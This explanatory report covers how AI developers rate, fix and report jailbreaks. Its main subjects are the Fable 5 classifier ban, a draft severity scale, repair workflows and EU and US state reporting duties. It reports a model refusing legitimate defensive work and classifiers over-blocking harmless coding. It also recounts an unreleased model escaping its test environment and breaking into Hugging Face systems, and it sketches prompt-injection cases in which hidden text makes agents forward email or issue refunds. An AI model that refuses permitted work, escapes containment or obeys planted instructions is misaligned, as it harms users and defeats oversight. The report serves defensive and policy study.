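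On 26 June, the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the negotiations had yielded "significant progress" and that the company was committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained restricted.

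The order was lifted after 18 days, longer than the one to ten days Anthropic had allowed for adjusting a classifier. The 18 days don't measure how long the repair took, because the government's decision also depended on the negotiations. Anthropic promised, among other things, to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for officials to test.

### Complaints about blocked work

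The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* lists among its main points that the new classifier wrongly flags more harmless programming tasks, but Anthropic's announcement does not state how large the increase is. Even a small increase could affect many people. If a service handled two million harmless coding requests a day and its false positive rate rose from 0.1% to 0.4%, it would block 6,000 more of them daily.

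Some of the blocking is deliberate. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories and treats each differently.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, authorised attempts to break into a system | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted people |
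| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

A blocked debugging request is therefore an error, and better training data may fix it. When the classifier blocks a security tester who has a client's permission to attack a network, it is working as intended, so only a change of policy or access controls would help. A team that counts all complaints together could spend weeks retraining a classifier to fix a problem caused by the team's own rules.

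One of these blocks occurred during the writing of the Resilient Cyber article. A request to Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks triggered the classifier, and Opus 4.8 took over. This caused little disruption, but a refusal during an attack can be more serious. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes what happened in July after an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and the change delayed its response.

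Bianco, who writes for Cisco's security research group, argues that such refusals hurt defenders more than attackers, because attackers can choose a less restricted model. This is a strong objection to blocking work that other models will do anyway, but it is weaker for the most difficult attacks, where Fable 5 might offer help that an attacker can't get elsewhere. The Hugging Face case doesn't show that Anthropic's June classifier was too strict, since Bianco doesn't name the model that refused.

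Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to have a fallback ready. Developers could record wrongly blocked requests in the same system as jailbreaks and assign someone to fix each one. Otherwise, only the people trying to make the classifier stricter have a deadline. Loosening a classifier can take a while even when a company intends to do it. Anthropic's update to Fable 5's biology safeguards, which greatly reduced unnecessary switches to a weaker model, came about two months after the release.

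### The draft severity scale

Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale after Fable 5 returned, and SecurityBrief UK covered it on 3 July. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners are helping to develop the scale. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What gets a low score | What gets a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
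| Breadth | The technique works on a single software flaw | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization refer to different skills. A jailbreak might take great skill with language models to carry out but produce attack code that impresses professional hackers. It would score high for capability gain and low for ease. Capability gain is smaller when the model's answers are unreliable. If a model lists 50 supposed flaws and only two are real, an attacker still needs an expert to pick out the real ones.

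The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

On a scale like this, adding scores amounts to multiplying the quantities they represent. If each point meant a threefold increase in danger, a jailbreak with 2 points for capability gain and 1 for breadth would be 3² × 3¹ = 27 times as dangerous as one with no points for either. The draft doesn't specify such a factor, but multiplication helps to explain the rule that a jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no danger, however easy it is to use and however many people know it. Without this rule, points from the other three axes could still raise its level.

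A score of zero on another axis doesn't end the scoring, because a technique that works on only one flaw can still do harm through that flaw, and a secret technique may leak.

Staff may raise the calculated level but may not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another open finding. The rule prevents managers from downgrading an inconvenient result, but an assessor can still give low scores in the first place, and a zero for capability gain makes any jailbreak informational.

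### Log4Shell and the need to score again

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging program that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored high for capability gain, because it would have given an attacker access to an enormous number of systems. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero and the level falls to CJS-0, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it.

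Old scores therefore go out of date. A team that never revisits them will fill its list of urgent work with jailbreaks that no longer give anyone an advantage. The rule against lowering a level presumably applies within one assessment, since the Log4Shell example would make no sense if the first score were permanent. Rescoring requires the assessor to record the date and the tools used for comparison.

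Severity can also rise. A confidential technique scores higher for discoverability once somebody posts it online. A jailbreak that was nearly useless on one model may be dangerous on a more capable successor. The obvious times to rescore are when a technique leaks, when the company releases a new model, and when another developer releases one that changes what is widely available.

A weakness in a better-protected model looks less serious if an assessor counts what other companies' models will do when jailbroken as "widely available". FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for two of the four models in its July test, at an estimated cost of under $300 each. Discounting a single finding this way is reasonable, because an attacker would take the easier route. But if every company reasons this way, each can point to the others' weak safeguards as a reason not to fix its own. An assessor could reduce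 the problem by scoring each finding twice, once against other models as they normally behave and once against jailbroken ones.

On this scale, the capability gain from Amazon's finding would be zero or close to it, if Anthropic's tests were representative. The finding, which led to two models being taken offline, might then have counted as only informational. Anthropic wrote the scale after arguing that the finding was minor, so this doesn't show that the scale is right. But a shared scale would have given the two sides a specific question to settle, namely whether the technique let Fable 5 do anything that weaker models could not.

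### Comparison with CVSS, and the objections

Anthropic cites CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, as a precedent for CJS. CVSS scores describe how a flaw could damage a particular system, while CJS scores describe what a jailbreak gives an attacker to use against other people's systems. Unlike the usual CVSS score, a CJS score should change over time, rising when a technique spreads and falling when ordinary tools catch up.

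Resilient Cyber calls the four axes "a solid foundation" but objects that they ignore where the model is used. The same jailbreak may be a nuisance in a customer service chatbot and a disaster in an agent that can change a company's live systems. Resilient Cyber expects most organisations to skip the extra work of adjusting the score to their own circumstances, just as they skipped it with CVSS.

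How much this objection matters depends on the attacker's aim. Someone who gets a model to write attack code can use the code elsewhere, so it hardly matters which product supplied it. If the attacker wants to turn an agent against its owner, the agent's permissions may matter more than any of Anthropic's four axes. A company that builds agents therefore needs its own assessment even if the model's developer has supplied a CJS level.

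The scale also has no axis for whether attackers are already using a jailbreak. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws records this for software. Ease and discoverability only suggest how likely such use is. Anthropic gives active attacks on power grids or banks as an example of the most severe class, so its staff would take those into account. Smaller attacks would affect the level only if somebody decided to raise it.

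Another objection is that developers would be grading their own weaknesses. In AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, argue that companies have a reason to understate severity because they like to advertise that their models withstand outside attacks. Gleave says that developers dispute even an established testing organisation's severity ratings and set repair schedules on their own. In its bounty programme for weapons jailbreaks, Anthropic itself judges submissions by an internal rubric, at its "sole criteria and discretion".

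Barton-Cooper and Gleave nevertheless support the CJS draft, because a published rubric is easier to challenge than a private one. They want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include such decisions in published statistics. They also want similar scales for other catastrophic risks. Resilient Cyber would prefer to hand the whole scale to an independent standards group.

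Anthropic concedes that any scoring method will be imperfect, but argues that even approximate scores help developers and governments communicate. It has invited criticism and asked other companies to take part. This response addresses the complaint about imprecision better than the one about self-grading, because adding more developers doesn't make the graders independent.

### Rival scales, and the position in November

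At least two alternatives existed before Anthropic's draft. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework of the security company 0DIN, which covers subjects such as illegal drugs, chemical and biological threats, and copyright. Each part measures how much prohibited content a model produces, from 0 to 100, and the results combine into a score from 0 to 10. Measuring prohibited content is easier to automate than judging capability gain, but an answer full of prohibited details could score high even if an attacker could find them in a library.

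The other alternative is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System from OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. It covers a wider range of problems, including corrupted training data and misaligned agents, and had reached version 0.8 by the summer. It borrows from SSVC, a decision-tree method for ranking software flaws. Resilient Cyber considers OWASP the most natural home for a common jailbreak scale, though its author discloses being a founding member of the project. The founders also include representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and US government agencies.

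In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS and reports that it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. Resilient Cyber had warned in the summer that the worst outcome would be a different scale for every developer and regulator. The proposal makes it more likely that several large developers will use the same terms, but they would still be rating their own products.

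### From a report to a finished repair

Rating a jailbreak's severity leads to a fix only if the report reaches the right people and somebody turns it into a task. Barton-Cooper describes emailing the company then called xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and receiving only an automatic reply. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Its channel for Fable 5's cybersecurity jailbreaks doesn't pay for reports, but anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement and may report the same jailbreak to other developers.

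Staff then try to reproduce the attack, using the same model version, product and settings as the reporter. One attempt is not enough, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a jailbreak works 20% of the time, five attempts will all fail about a third of the time, and a hurried reviewer might dismiss a real weakness. Staff would need 14 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

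Next, the team merges duplicates. Two reports belong together if the same repair should stop both, even if the prompts look nothing alike. The grouping is a guess until the team has tried a repair. If one of the merged attacks still works afterwards, it needs its own entry, or the team will lose track of it when they close the group. The team can split the group again if they have kept every original prompt and the names of everyone who reported it.

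The cause of a failure determines which layer of defence to change. Suppose 14 people report different ways of getting harmful requests past a classifier by putting them in spreadsheets. If the product never sends the spreadsheet's text to the classifier, an engineer needs to fix that connection, and the team could spend days retraining the classifier on more examples without solving the problem. If all 14 reports came from one abusive customer's activity, banning the account might stop the immediate harm, but other people could still use the same gap.

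Each finding also needs one named owner and a deadline. If a whole team is assigned to it, everyone can easily assume that somebody else is working on it. Anthropic has promised to begin temporary measures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class. For the other levels, a company has to decide how quickly to act, preferably with separate deadlines for limiting the harm and for the lasting repair. The spreadsheet problem might produce this entry.

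| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence | 14 reports merged; the main example worked in 6 of 20 attempts |
| Cause | The product does not send spreadsheet text to the classifier |
| Owner | One named engineer on the uploads team |
| Temporary measure | Turn off spreadsheet uploads for new accounts within one day |
| Lasting repair | Send the extracted text to the classifier within ten days |
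| Retest | All 14 reported attacks, 50 new variants and 10,000 harmless spreadsheets |
| End of temporary measure | Restore uploads after the retest; review on day 14 if still off |

The temporary measure has its own end date because it blocks harmless work. Without one, new customers might still be unable to upload spreadsheets months after the repair, and nobody would be responsible for noticing.

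After the repair, the team reruns the reported attacks and checks the update against its release gate. Before the repair, the main example worked in 6 of 20 attempts. If the repair had done nothing, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be less than one in a thousand, so 20 failures would be strong evidence that something had changed. They would not prove that the attack had stopped working, because an attack with a success rate as high as 14% would still fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. The new variants therefore matter, and a severe finding deserves many more attempts.

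A finding ends when the retest succeeds and the owner closes it, or when someone with the authority to do so accepts the risk in writing. Acceptance is sometimes the right decision, because a company that insisted on eliminating every jailbreak would never finish. Resilient Cyber cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't establish how hard the remaining attacks are to find, so it doesn't justify leaving an easy one unfixed.

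The written decision should give the reason, the name of the person who accepted the risk and the events that would reopen the finding. Marking a finding "low priority" is not enough, because it can then stay open for years without anyone having accepted the risk.

### Three findings in one morning

Suppose a developer with a general chatbot and an email agent confirms three findings on the same day. The first is a prompt, shared thousands of times on social media, that makes the chatbot explain an old software flaw that every scanner detects. The second is a technique that makes the model write working attacks on many kinds of software. A researcher spent four months developing it and has told nobody else. The third is hidden text on several websites that makes the email agent forward its user's messages to a stranger. Monitoring shows this has already happened to 30 users.

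| | Public prompt | Researcher's technique | Hidden text on websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None | High | Does not fit the scale |
| Breadth | Not scored | High | Does not fit the scale |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Moderate | Does not fit the scale |
| Discoverability | Not scored | None while it stays secret | Does not fit the scale |
| Result | CJS-0 | High enough to need urgent work | Needs another method |
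| Priority | Third | Second | First |

The public prompt will probably attract the most attention from journalists and executives, but it deserves the least work. Before closing the finding, the team should check whether the same prompt can produce something more dangerous, because Anthropic's tests of Amazon's examples left a similar question open. If it can't, the team can accept the risk and reopen the finding if somebody later uses it that way.

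The researcher's technique could do far more damage. The team has some time while it stays secret, but another attacker might discover it. The exact CJS level would depend on the scores, and staff could raise it if they didn't expect to have a repair soon. The team should start on a lasting repair that day, search past conversations for signs that anyone else has used the technique, and tell other developers if it works on their models.

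The hidden text belongs first because it is already harming people and the company can limit the harm within hours. The CJS scale is a poor fit because the attacker gains access to somebody's email, not help with a difficult cyberattack, so an assessor might give a capability gain of zero and label the theft "informational". It works better to ask questions like those in CISA's decision tree, such as whether attackers are using the weakness, how many users it exposes, whether the attack can run automatically and how much control it gives. The team could stop the agent from forwarding mail to new addresses without the user's approval, warn the 30 users, and then train the model to ignore such instructions.

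The scale also covers only cybersecurity, so it leaves out jailbreaks for biological weapons, fraud and other subjects. A developer can still ask how much help these jailbreaks give and how easily they spread, but it would need experts in those subjects to define a large capability gain.

Although the hidden text ranks first, the team can work on the researcher's technique at the same time, because the engineers who control the agent's permissions are probably not the ones who train its classifiers. The order matters when both repairs need the same people, and it can change during the day. If the researcher's technique appeared on a public forum that afternoon, after the team had blocked the forwarding, it would become the most urgent of the three.

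## Review calendars, public reports and legal duties since 2025

Ranking findings by severity helps a team decide what to fix first, but it doesn't ensure that the team keeps looking for new weaknesses or tells customers and governments how well its defences work. Companies have started to schedule these reviews and reports, and since 2025 the European Union, California and New York have written some dates into rules.

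### Dates and events

A review can start on a scheduled date or after an event, such as a new model release, an agent's connection to a new tool, or a serious attack.

A company that reviews its defences only on fixed dates will often test changes too late. If it holds reviews every January and July and connects its agent to a payment system in February, the new connection goes untested for five months. Reviews triggered by events happen only if someone notices the event. Staff may miss a gradual change in attackers' methods, or may not notice that a safeguard is off, as happened with Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers. A monthly check would probably have revealed that failure much sooner.

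An event-based rule can also miss small changes that add up. Suppose a company reviews a model whenever its total training compute doubles, then carries out three rounds of further training that each raise the total by 40%. No single round doubles it, but together they multiply it by 1.4³, or about 2.7. The company will catch this only if it compares each new total with the total at the last review.

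METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, schedules tests by both events and the calendar. During development, a company using the template runs light tests each time effective compute doubles, after each later stage of training, and before the model gets new tools. The company carries out a full assessment before release, after material changes, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with a few exceptions. METR based the template mainly on European and Californian rules and does not claim that following it would make a model safe enough.

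Other advice sets no fixed interval. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends updating threat models, which describe who might attack and how, as new incidents and research appear. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming* recommends matching the schedule to each agent's risk.

The table also includes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign as a way of complying with the AI Act, and two state laws on the most powerful models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

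| How often | What happens | Who does it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the clock | Staff watch the main channels for jailbreak reports | Anthropic, which was setting up the team in mid-2026 | Company commitment |
| Continuously | Automated attackers test a deployed model | OpenAI, for GPT-5.6 | Company commitment |
| At each deployment and on a schedule | Automated scans test an agent | Firms that follow AWS | Advice |
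| Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Developer sends the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers in California, and in New York from 2027 | Legal duty |
| Every six months, with exceptions | Developer updates its report on its most capable models | Signatories of the EU Code | Company commitment, used to meet a legal duty |
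| Every six months, with exceptions | Developer repeats the full risk assessment of its most capable models | Firms that follow METR's template | Advice |
| At least once a year | Developer reassesses its ASL-3 safeguards | Anthropic | Company commitment |
| At least once a year | Developer reviews its published safety framework | Large developers in California, and in New York from 2027 | Legal duty |
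| With each new or substantially modified model | Developer publishes a transparency report | Frontier developers in California, and in New York from 2027 | Legal duty |

The shortest review intervals come from promises or advice, and the legal duties mostly concern documents. Neither state law sets a date for retesting a classifier or a deadline for fixing a jailbreak. A developer that adjusted its classifiers every ten days would do so about 18 times between two of the EU's six-monthly reports.

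Promises and legal duties overlap more than the table suggests. California requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so a developer that promises quarterly red teaming in its framework could break the law by skipping a quarter. This requirement makes such promises more credible, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less.

### Testing an agent built on another company's model

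Most organisations that use AI can't retrain the model they use or change its developer's classifiers, but they can control what their agent reads, which tools it has and when it needs a person's approval.

AWS recommends combining automated scans with regular exercises in which people attack the agent. It warns against testing only at launch and against relying on ordinary software tests that leave out prompt injection or false information planted in an agent's memory. For each attack scenario, the firm deploying the agent writes down what should detect the attack and what result would count as a success. The attackers and defenders then review the results together and update the alarms, permissions and instructions for handling incidents. AWS sells several of the tools it recommends, but a firm can follow the same method with other tools.

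Suppose a hotel chain tests its booking agent with a guest message containing hidden text that tells the agent to refund the booking to a stranger's card. The chain has a rule that blocks refunds to any card that wasn't used to pay for the booking. In 50 trials, the model attempts the refund eight times and the rule stops seven of those attempts. The chain can fix the rule itself, but it should also report all eight attempts to the developer, who can retrain the model. If the chain recorded only the refund that went through, it would not see how heavily it depends on the rule.

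The hotel should rerun its scenarios before switching to a new version of the model, even if the developer describes that version as safer. AWS advises firms to keep old scenarios and results in versioned storage, which lets the hotel compare the new model's results with the old one's. If the new model attempts the refund in 20 of 50 trials, the hotel can postpone the switch or require a person to approve refunds.

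### The European Code

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, when the European Commission could begin to request information, demand access to models or order recalls. Companies may comply without following the Code, but it gives the clearest account of what the EU expects.

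The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to models with "systemic risk". The EU AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

Each signatory writes a framework describing how it manages the risks. It assesses the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works, for example if its safeguards have become materially less effective. Before releasing a model, it also prepares a Model Report for the EU's AI Office, in which it explains why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. The report includes all the test results needed to understand the risks, at least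 five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the known limitations of the safeguards. The samples help officials notice problems that a success rate can hide, such as a grader that counts refusals as harmful answers.

The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking, but sets no maximum attack success rate. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show why access to both the full product and a less protected version is useful. The version without classifiers had a weakness that the full product hid. Signatories also may not train on evaluators' prompts without permission, which helps hidden test attacks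 stay useful for longer.

A developer has to update the Model Report when something materially undermines its argument that the risks are acceptable. Serious incidents, near misses and new research showing that the original tests were misleading can all do this. If the update is needed because the developer changed the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise, it has "a reasonable amount of time". Each update comes with a changelog.

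A developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" (roughly, what its setup allows it to do) have not changed. This exception could apply even if attackers have found new ways past the safeguards during those six months. A serious jailbreak would still require an update, but only once the developer knew about it. The AI Office might interpret the exception more narrowly, because the Code's appendix lists vulnerability to the removal of guardrails under a heading that includes affordances.

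### California and New York

California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

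A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, applies safeguards and uses outside experts to check that the safeguards work. It must review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. With each new or substantially modified model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but doesn't require developers to report attack success rates or run a particular test.

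The developer's framework also describes how the developer decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A company could probably retrain a separate safety classifier many times without needing a new report, since the frontier model itself would be the same. Customers might therefore see no new public report after an update that greatly changed which attacks get through.

New York copied much of this. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how amendments signed on 27 March brought the RAISE Act close to SB 53. The amendments removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and a yearly independent audit requirement. They also removed protections for employees who report safety concerns, which California has kept. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million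 for later ones, while California's is $1 million for each violation.

The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a date that Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) still listed in late October. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires the same yearly review and sets the same 30-day limit as California's law. The main difference for a security team is the time allowed for reporting incidents, which the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) sets out.

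| | EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | Rules in effect; enforcement due from August 2026 | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for an incident report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the usual report | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

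The EU Code gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution and must analyse the cause, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

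### When a jailbreak becomes a reportable incident

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 a researcher privately shows a developer a universal jailbreak for its safeguards against cyberattacks, and nobody has yet used it to cause harm. California would probably not require an incident report. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by stolen or altered model weights or by loss of control. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An unexploited jailbreak fits none of these categories. The EU Code might require the developer to update its Model Report, but it would set no fixed deadline.

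Suppose an attacker uses the jailbreak to break into a company and causes $20 million of damage. If this counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, an EU signatory has five days to report it. The attack would probably still fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. New York uses the same definition.

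If the attack were large enough to require a report in all three places and the developer learned of it on 1 February, the report would be due on 4 February in New York, 6 February in the EU and 16 February in California. The developer would probably prepare one initial report in time for New York's deadline and add to it later.

The state deadlines therefore leave largely open how quickly a company must deal with jailbreaks. Reporting every jailbreak would overwhelm officials, but if companies report only catastrophic harm, officials may not learn of a serious weakness until someone has exploited it. Companies could instead confidentially report any jailbreak above a certain level on a severity scale, as long as someone other than the developer could check the rating.

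### What the federal order does and doesn't share

The federal government has taken a voluntary approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, directed the Treasury to work with other agencies to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can use it to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute patches. The White House (2026) announced in July that the clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, had begun to receive and rank flaws.

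*GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, explains that the new platform collects reports generated with AI and passes some of them to an older one run by CERT/CC, the security centre at Carnegie Mellon. Staff there contact the software's makers and coordinate disclosure.

GOLD EAGLE handles software flaws, so it is poorly suited to jailbreaks. If a jailbroken model finds a flaw in a bank's software, the clearinghouse can help the bank patch it, but another attacker can use the same jailbreak to look for other flaws. Somebody still has to report the jailbreak to the model's developer and to other developers whose models may have the same weakness.

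A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information can protect companies from liability and keep their submissions out of public records, if they meet its conditions. In July 2026, K&L Gates warned that these protections were authorised only until 30 September and that the government had not explained how they would apply to GOLD EAGLE. Companies should therefore check the current law before submitting anything sensitive.

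A separate section of the order directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Developers may give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence. Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic invited to meet with Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026) reports that officials had finalised the voluntary tests by 3 August. The tests measure a model's abilities, not how well its safeguards stop an attacker from using them.

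Federal action could change the state duties. Both states can let developers meet their incident reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule. According to Cooley, the White House was urging Congress in March to override state AI laws. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, described a bipartisan draft in June that would temporarily override some of them.

### The companies' own threat reports

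Developers also publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. OpenAI published them in February, June and October 2025. Anthropic published them in April and August, and in November it reported on a single spying campaign. Google's threat intelligence team reported on misuse of Gemini in January and November.

The companies count different things, so adding up their totals would be meaningless. OpenAI counts networks, meaning groups of accounts that it judges to be part of one operation, and it disrupted more than 40 between February 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic selects individual cases and describes each in detail. Google largely organises its findings around hacking groups and influence operations that its analysts already follow. A hacking group with 30 accounts could be one network in OpenAI's count, two cases in Anthropic's reports if it ran two schemes, and part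 of a longer profile in Google's.

The three companies also emphasised different trends in 2025. OpenAI found that attackers mostly added AI to old methods to work faster. Anthropic described attackers moving from asking a model for advice to having it carry out much of an attack, as in one extortion scheme that affected at least 17 organisations. Google reported malware that queries a language model while running, for example to rewrite its own code. All three trends could be happening at once, since each company sees mainly its own users and the groups its analysts follow.

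None of these reports can show by itself whether misuse is becoming more common. Like attack counts from a company's own logs, the number of published cases depends on total traffic and on how much misuse the company detects, but it also depends on how many cases the company decides to publish. Suppose 100 harmful operations use a service in each of two years. In the first year, the company detects 10 and publishes five. In the second, it detects 20 and publishes 15, so the number of published cases triples although the amount of misuse is the same.

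A useful threat report would include a measure of traffic, explain any changes in detection and define a case the same way each time. It could also include an estimate of the detection rate, such as the share of bounty participants' jailbreaks that Anthropic's offline monitoring catches. Even an optimistic estimate would help readers interpret the number of cases.

The case descriptions are useful even without a reliable trend. For example, if another developer learns that attackers have started to divide a task among several accounts, it can look for the same pattern in its own logs and add examples to its regression set.

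### What a useful robustness report contains

A threat report describes attacks that a company found, while a robustness report describes how well a particular system resisted attacks that testers chose. The robustness report therefore needs enough detail for someone to repeat the test or compare its results with those of the previous test. The entries below are invented and could fit on one page.

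| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| System | Chat product with the September model, October classifiers and standard system prompt |
| Attackers and their access | Six outside specialists with automated tools; they saw replies but not classifier scores, and the company did not ban them |
| Limits | 40 hours per person; up to 100 attempts at each of 300 harmful goals |
| Result | Attackers reached 9 goals, or 3%; 95% confidence interval about 1.4% to 5.6% |
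| False positives | 64 of 80,000 harmless requests flagged, or 0.08%; 0.05% in the last report |
| Changes since the last report | New classifier; same goals and time limits; two of the six attackers are new |
| Fixes | 14 confirmed findings: 11 fixed, 1 accepted as a risk, 2 open, one of them 19 days overdue |

The model's name alone would not identify the system, because the classifiers and system prompt can change while the model stays the same. The entry on access helps readers judge how the test differs from a real attack. These specialists' work was easier because they could continue after behaviour that would normally lead to a ban, but harder than in some academic tests because they could not see the classifiers' scores.

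The confidence interval shows how far the 3% could be from the true rate if the 300 goals are a random sample of the goals that matter. It doesn't account for a better attacker or a new technique. The report should give separate results for each subject and type of attack when there are enough data, since nine successes in biology would need a different response from nine spread over many subjects.

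The false positives show how much the defence inconveniences ordinary users. In this example, the classifier wrongly flags 60% more harmless requests than before. That increase may be reasonable if security improves greatly, but customers should be able to see it.

Outsiders rarely learn about open and overdue fixes. A company's attack success rate doesn't show how quickly it fixes weaknesses, and a company with a low rate may still have left a serious one open for months. Managers can easily lower the number of overdue fixes by extending deadlines or accepting risks instead of fixing them, so the report should include accepted risks, extended deadlines and the age of the oldest serious finding. The EU Code calls for a changelog and a description of how safeguards fall short, but neither state law requires a list of unfinished fixes.

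### What to publish and what to withhold

Publishing this information can help attackers. They can copy a working prompt, and even the statement that translated requests often get through could show them where to start. A jailbreak that the company has fixed can still help them, because other companies' models may have the same weakness.

Secrecy also causes problems. Customers cannot compare products, researchers cannot check the company's claims, and other developers may learn of a technique only when somebody uses it against them. The non-disclosure agreement in Anthropic's weapons bounty programme has this drawback.

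A developer can avoid much of the conflict by separating the results from the method. Publishing that attackers reached 9 of 300 goals, or that one serious repair is 19 days late, gives an attacker very little help. The prompts, the classifier's threshold and the exact gap still open would help far more, and can stay in a confidential version. If a weakness is easy to find once somebody knows it exists, the developer could also wait until after the repair to name the affected product.

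European and US state rules already lead developers to keep a full version and a public version of their documents. Under the EU Code, developers give the AI Office the full Model Report, except for anything that national security law requires them to remove. Where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, they also publish a summary that leaves out commercially sensitive material and details that would weaken the safeguards. California and New York let developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why, and must keep the original for five years.

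California and New York also keep individual incident reports out of public records. California must produce an anonymized yearly summary of incidents from January 2027, and New York must do the same from January 2028. These summaries will be more useful if they distinguish, for example, failed safeguards from stolen model weights, although with only a few incidents a year, even that might identify the company involved.

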